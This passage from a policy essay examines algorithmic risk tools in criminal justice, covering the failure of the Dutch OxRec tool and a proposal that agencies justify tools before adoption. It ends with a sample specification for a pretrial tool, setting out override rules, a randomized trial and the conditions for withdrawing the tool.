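A recent Dutch case supports much of this argument. Reclassering Nederland tells the public on its *Netherlands probation service* page that decisions always rest with the professional. The country's probation organisations used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to advise prosecutors and judges. They had used it since 2018, according to van Bruggen (2026), the state secretary responsible.

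In February 2026, the Dutch justice inspectorate reported that the OxRec software had swapped its formulas for prisoners and suspects. The inspectorate's press release, published by Privacy-Web, states that OxRec misjudged the risk in about a quarter of recommendations. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that inspectors considered underestimated risk the most serious error, and that the service has stopped using the system. Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, told NL Times (2026) that inspectors were wrong to say the tool relied on old Swedish data, because researchers had adapted it for the Netherlands, but this does not explain the swapped formulas.

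As in Allegheny County, professionals may have compensated for some of the wrong scores in individual cases, but years of human review did not lead the service to fix the fault.

### Requiring evidence before adoption

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify a tool before they use it. An agency would first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show that it is accurate, fair and open to inspection. Some uses would be unacceptable however accurate the tool was. The agency would also need evidence that people can oversee the tool, first from experiments with the public, then with the professionals who would use it. If the evidence were good enough, the agency could introduce the tool and continue to monitor it.

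In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the case and decide whether to approve it. Green's model for this is a 2018 law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology after a public discussion.

Green's proposal would make it harder for leaders to blame frontline staff, because the leaders would have signed the justification. It would also expose weak claims earlier. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that Michigan had a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels and planned to start testing it on 1 December 2026. Officials expect it to predict violence about 30% more accurately, but their announcement does not explain how they calculated this. Michigan is sensibly starting with selected prisons, but under Green's proposal it would first have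 to publish the calculation and evidence that staff make better decisions with the system.

A tool can also fail because an agency cannot act on its predictions. In *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (Hendrix, 2026), Green describes helping to build a model that identified properties in Memphis in need of investment, then learning that the city lacked the money to act on it. A court could have the same problem if it bought a tool to identify people for treatment programmes that had no free places. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) applies a framework to different AI tools in hypothetical situations to help agencies think through such decisions.

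The main drawback of Green's proposal is delay. Keeping a tool out of court leaves decisions to judges alone, and New York's judges made many avoidable mistakes without one. A small county might also be unable to afford the experiments. These objections are weaker for tools like the PSA, since many counties already use them and could share the cost of an experiment.

Evidence gathered before a tool is adopted also cannot replace case-by-case review, because a tool can pass every test and audit and still be wrong about Daniel. Singh and Castillo cite reporting that record-keeping errors contributed to parole refusals for prisoners who had made substantial progress. Someone has to look at the individual file to prevent that kind of mistake.

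Green partly accepts this. The proposal keeps human oversight, and Green cites the philosopher Reuben Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgement in decisions that involve ethics and context. The disagreement is mostly about what human review can justify. A judge's ability to help Daniel is a good reason to give him a hearing, but it is not a reason to adopt a tool that misjudges thousands of others.

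### A specification for a pretrial tool

As an illustration, a county could combine these ideas in the following rules for a tool like the PSA. No court has tested these rules as a package. The tool would recommend one of three levels of release conditions for some defendants and would never recommend cash bail or detention.

| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Checking the facts | An officer enters the facts, and the defence lawyer can challenge them before the hearing. Software recalculates the score after any correction. |
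| First view | The judge reads the file and records a provisional decision before seeing the score. |
| Who may override | Only the judge. Officers may report extra facts but may not change the score or the recommendation. |
| Grounds for a harsh override | A specific fact that the tool does not use and that makes pretrial misconduct more likely. If the judge relies on the charge, the judge must explain what it adds about risk. |
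| Grounds for a lenient override | A specific fact that makes misconduct less likely, or serious harm to the defendant or their family. |
| Second reviewer | A second judge reviews any override that leaves someone in jail, including through unaffordable bail. This happens within two days, and the reviewer does not see the first decision before deciding. |
| What the county logs | The facts and any corrections, the score, the provisional and final decisions, the reason, the length of the hearing, whether the person got out, and any later misconduct. |

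Daniel's scores of 4 and 5 would lead to a recommendation of Level 2. If his lawyer showed the judge a hospital letter, the judge could choose Level 1 and record the letter as the reason. To choose Level 3, the judge would have to explain why the car theft made Daniel more likely to miss court or offend again, rather than just writing "car theft".

For the first two years, the county would run a trial roughly the size of Utah's, withholding the tool in a random half of about 10,000 hearings. It would set the conditions for withdrawing the tool before the trial began.

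| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Auditors rescore 300 random cases and find errors in more than 5% | Suspend the tool, correct the fault and review the affected cases |
| A score's AUC is not reliably above 0.55, overall or in any group large enough to test | Withdraw that score |
| Detention is not at least 3 percentage points lower with the tool, or misconduct is more than 2 points higher | Withdraw the whole tool |
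| Judges' overrides lead to more misconduct than the tool's ranking would at the same release rate | Keep the tool but narrow the grounds for overrides |

The thresholds are policy choices, and another county might reasonably pick different ones. With 5,000 hearings in each half, the margin of error on a detention rate of around 25% would be less than 2 points, so the county could expect to detect a 3-point fall. If the tool made no difference, the county would withdraw it because it would not justify its cost.

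Under the second condition, a county can remove one score and keep the other. Policy Research examined the PSA in Pennington County, South Dakota, using 4,570 cases from 2018 to 2021. The missed-court score did not separate higher-risk people from lower-risk people, but the new-arrest score did so fairly well. Both scores worked less well for Native American people than for white people, and less well for women than for men. The researchers advised the county to use the missed-court score only for decisions about services, clarify its override procedures, and monitor the effects of those procedures.

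An outside body, such as the county's elected board, should apply the withdrawal rules on a fixed date, without needing the court's or the supplier's agreement. In the Netherlands, researchers warned the justice ministry about OxRec's use of postcodes in 2020, but the probation service did not stop using the tool until 2026.
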